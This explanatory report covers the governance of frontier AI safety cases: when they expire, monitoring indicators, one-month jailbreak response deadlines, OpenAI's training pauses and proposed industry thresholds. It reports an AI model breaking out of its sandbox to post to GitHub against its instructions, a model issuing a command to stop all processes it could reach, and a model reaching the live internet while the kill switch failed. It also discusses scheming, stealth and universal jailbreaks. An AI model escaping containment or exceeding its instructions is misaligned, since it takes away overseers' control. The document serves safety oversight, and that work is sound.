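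This works only if the buffer is large enough. Suppose the critical level corresponds to tasks that take a person 28 hours, DeepMind tests every six months, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. (The 28 hours and the testing interval are invented.) Models would improve by a factor of about 2.8 between tests, so the alert threshold could be no higher than about 10 hours. If a round of tests came two months late, models would improve by a factor of four, and a model just below the threshold could have a successor capable of 40-hour tasks. The buffer also depends on fairly smooth progress, and some abilities can change suddenly, as the jump in control over written reasoning between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shows.

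*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers obtain a justified estimate of how long a case is valid. The external reviewers' main concern was that DeepMind argues its model lacks stealth and situational awareness, but situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make AI products more useful. DeepMind is therefore working to add many of the abilities whose absence the case relies on. The reviewers concluded that the case should include an argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

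For DeepMind's case, an obvious condition would be a Gemini model passing both the stealth tests and the situational awareness tests, since the argument holds only if the model fails at least one. Another would be the discovery that a model had hidden a harmful change from the staff who check its work. Such conditions are most useful when they leave little room for interpretation. "An agent in a training sandbox reaches the live internet" is a better condition than "a serious incident" because logs can show whether it happened, while people can argue at length about what is serious.

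OpenAI's framework similarly requires the company to document why it accepts a model's risks, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If the company writes those conditions precisely, a reviewer could check whether any of them has occurred without reassessing the whole case.

The reviewers also describe how a safety case could become invalid before the model it covers has done anything wrong. An earlier model could weaken the company's defences, either because it was misaligned or because staff relied on it too much, and a later model could then exploit the weakness. For example, if staff had let an AI system take over most code review, a safety case that assumed careful human review would be out of date even if the new model passed every test. Conditions for voiding a case should therefore cover the company's procedures as well as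 the model.

### Dynamic safety cases

Rewriting a whole safety case after every change would take too long. In 2024 researchers proposed a Dynamic Safety Case Management System for frontier AI, which adapts methods from self-driving cars. For each important claim, the developer chooses an indicator, which is a measurement it tracks while the system is in use, and sets a limit for it. If a measurement passes its limit, software flags the claim and the conclusions that depend on it, and staff re-argue only that part of the case.

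For example, the earlier claim that a developer could respond to a new type of cyberattack within seven days allowed one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for shutting the model off. If detection took three days in a drill, the total would rise to nine days, and the software would flag both the detection claim and the seven-day conclusion. Staff could restore the conclusion by speeding up detection or by cutting the revision time to three days. They would not need to re-argue the shutdown step.

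Setting the limits is difficult because low ones cause frequent false alarms. Suppose that a developer claims its safeguards let through 1% of one kind of attack, and checks this every week with 100 varied, independent attempts. If the claim is right, about one attempt a week will succeed. If the developer flagged every week with two or more successes, it would get about 14 false alarms a year. If it flagged only weeks with four or more, it would get about one. With this higher limit, if the true rate rose to 5%, the developer would still have a 74% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance within two. The higher limit is probably better, because staff who get a false alarm every month may stop taking the flags seriously.

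Such a system can only detect problems that its indicators measure. The weekly test would not reveal a new jailbreak unless the developer kept adding new attacks to it. The system would also record a fall in alerts as an improvement, even if alerts fell only because the model had become harder to monitor.

Re-arguing only part of a case is also risky if several parts rely on the same evidence. A developer might use its ability to read a model's reasoning to support claims about alignment, monitoring and whether the model deliberately underperformed in capability tests. If the reasoning became harder to read, all three claims would need review, even if they appeared in different parts of the document. The software therefore has to record which evidence each claim uses and how the claims fit together.

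In their misuse case, Clymer and colleagues similarly describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". The red team keeps searching for weaknesses after release, and the developer feeds the results into the uplift model to estimate risk continuously. If the estimate rises towards the limit, the developer can see this before the case becomes false, but still needs enough time to act.

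### The one-month deadline

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer has to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the assistant. The developer therefore has to show that risk would stay below the limit for at least a month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

They tested the deadline by simulation. In each run, novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Many runs together show how the frequency of successful attacks changes after the jailbreak appears. With one set of example parameters, risk took three months to cross the limit, so a response within one month would have been fast enough. They chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, and the three-month figure depends on the parameters, so both are only illustrative.

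Risk rises gradually in the simulation because attempts take time, and people who are partway through when the jailbreak appears benefit from it for only part of their project. In the earlier uplift example, each month of work added 1% to the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant and 2% with the unprotected one. The table applies this example to attempts that end at different times after the jailbreak and shows their chance of success.

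| Time since the jailbreak | Attempts that take six months | Attempts that take one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% |
| Two weeks | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| One month | 7% | 2% |
| Three months | 9% | 2% |
| Six months | 12% | 2% |

The scheme doesn't work for fast harms because the risk reaches the limit too soon. Suppose the limit is 50% above the risk before the jailbreak. If each attempt to cause harm takes six months, as in the published simulation, the risk reaches the limit after three months. If each attempt takes one month, the risk reaches it after two weeks, so a one-month deadline would be too late. For an attack that takes 15 hours, like the network takeover in AISI's test, the risk would reach it in under eight hours.

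The deadline also depends on how close the risk is to the limit when the jailbreak appears. If the limit were 10% higher than the existing risk, even six-month attempts would cross it in about 18 days. To be sure of a month, the developer would have to keep the risk at or below 86% of the limit, or about $860,000 a year if the limit is $1 million.

The month needed for a correction begins when the developer discovers the jailbreak, which may be long after it appears. If risk takes three months to reach the limit and a correction takes one, the developer has two months to discover the jailbreak. If the developer relied only on reviews every six months, a jailbreak that appeared at a random time would have a two-in-three chance of being discovered too late. Reviews every two months would be frequent enough in this example.

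Fixing the jailbreak doesn't take back the help attackers have already received. In the example with six-month attempts, if the developer repaired the safeguards after exactly one month, the chance of success would stay at 7% for another five months and return to 6% a month after that. A safety case should count this remaining risk even if the developer meets its deadline.

The simulation assumes that once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves as if it had none, which is the worst case. It also assumes that a user's progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they now have, and that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. The last assumption is doubtful, because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If those people can finish quickly, risk will rise faster than the simulation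 predicts.

Clymer and colleagues also advise developers to practise their response before release. A drill would show whether staff can retrain a classifier or restrict access within the month. It would be weaker evidence of whether managers would agree to restrict a product that was earning money.

### Pauses in practice

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a rule to pause an activity after an alert about an AI agent's misconduct, unless staff can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools after determining on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

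Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, which is the right default because the people who want the run to continue have to show that it is safe. OpenAI's September guidelines go further, proposing an alert system that, according to The Indian Express, would contact an on-call person and automatically pause the affected run before it led to harm. An automatic pause doesn't depend on someone reading the alert in time, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. Ten false alarms a day, each stopping a run for half an hour, would reduce training by five hours a day.

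OpenAI had already withdrawn one model from use by its own staff earlier in the summer. In an example OpenAI gives from an internal test, the model was told to post results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but results for the public benchmark it was working on were meant to be posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and six later record-setting entries cite it, so withdrawing the model did not undo the effects of what it had published.

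Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop in that computing environment, and the command failed only because it timed out. A reviewer could reasonably rate that case as more serious, since the command would have caused more disruption if it had run.

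The Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking abilities led to the pauses in August. OpenAI said both underscored the growing risks. The incident showed that containment was weaker than OpenAI had assumed, and the evidence about Astra meant that containment would have to be stronger. Either would have been a good reason to reopen a safety case that relied on sandboxes.

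OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before allowing it to resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it carried out smaller ones. Help Net Security reports that many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments in mid-August, and that safety and alignment work had priority. This priority makes sense because OpenAI needed the results of that work to decide whether the other jobs could resume.

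OpenAI said it wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run. It did not specify in that statement what level of evidence would be enough. Developers should set that level before they pause, or early in the pause, because each week of delay costs money and makes it more tempting to accept whatever evidence is available.

A second pause followed in September, after a model in training reached the live internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the company's kill switch failed. A fast alert is of limited use if staff cannot stop the model, so developers should test the stop mechanism as often as the monitor. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training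 environment* discussed resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in a separate decision. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the model was not one of those whose training OpenAI had paused after the September breach. OpenAI stopped the release because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing, so there was no product to withdraw from customers. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model. Those models will need new alignment tests, because further training could remove the problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release, hide them or add others.

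Withdrawing a released model is harder because customers depend on it. Under its framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further mitigations reduce that risk enough. The framework has no equally direct rule for a model whose risk rises above that level after release, although it commits OpenAI to updating its report and containing incidents. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June because of a government order.

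Courts may become another route to withdrawal. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it has guardrails approved by third parties, according to thezvi, who doesn't know whether the lawsuit has merit. A developer that has defined when it would withdraw a model, and can show that it follows those rules, would have a stronger argument against such an order.

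### Shared thresholds

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it proposed industry-wide capability limits on 30 November 2026, A News reports. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of thresholds. Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements that each threshold would require.

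Thresholds like these would work as event triggers for the whole industry. A safety case could be valid until capabilities reached an agreed level, rather than until a fixed date, which can come too late if progress speeds up. Rivals would have to meet the same requirement, so a developer would lose less by stopping to improve its monitoring.

The main difficulty is choosing the measure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's suggested measures include perplexity, which OpenAI considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and that OpenAI has published its own progress on it even though the figures are commercially sensitive. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into pieces, so developers would need a common procedure to compare results. It also measures only the model, so if someone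 published a universal jailbreak, the safeguards would stop working but perplexity would not change. Developers would therefore still need dates and other triggers for cases about misuse.

Developers could adjust the limits as their confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques improves, People Matters reports. They need this flexibility because nobody yet knows which safeguards a much more capable model would need. But companies that can move their own thresholds may do so when they want to pass one. An independent body could set the thresholds instead. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form an organisation by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, although its founders would be the companies that the thresholds restrict.

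Competition law may also be an obstacle, since regulators could object to rivals agreeing to delay their products. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its most capable new models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. He did not ask Anthropic to announce or commit to this because of legal concerns. He argues that the antitrust problem disappears if companies make an agreement in response to a law or a lawsuit.
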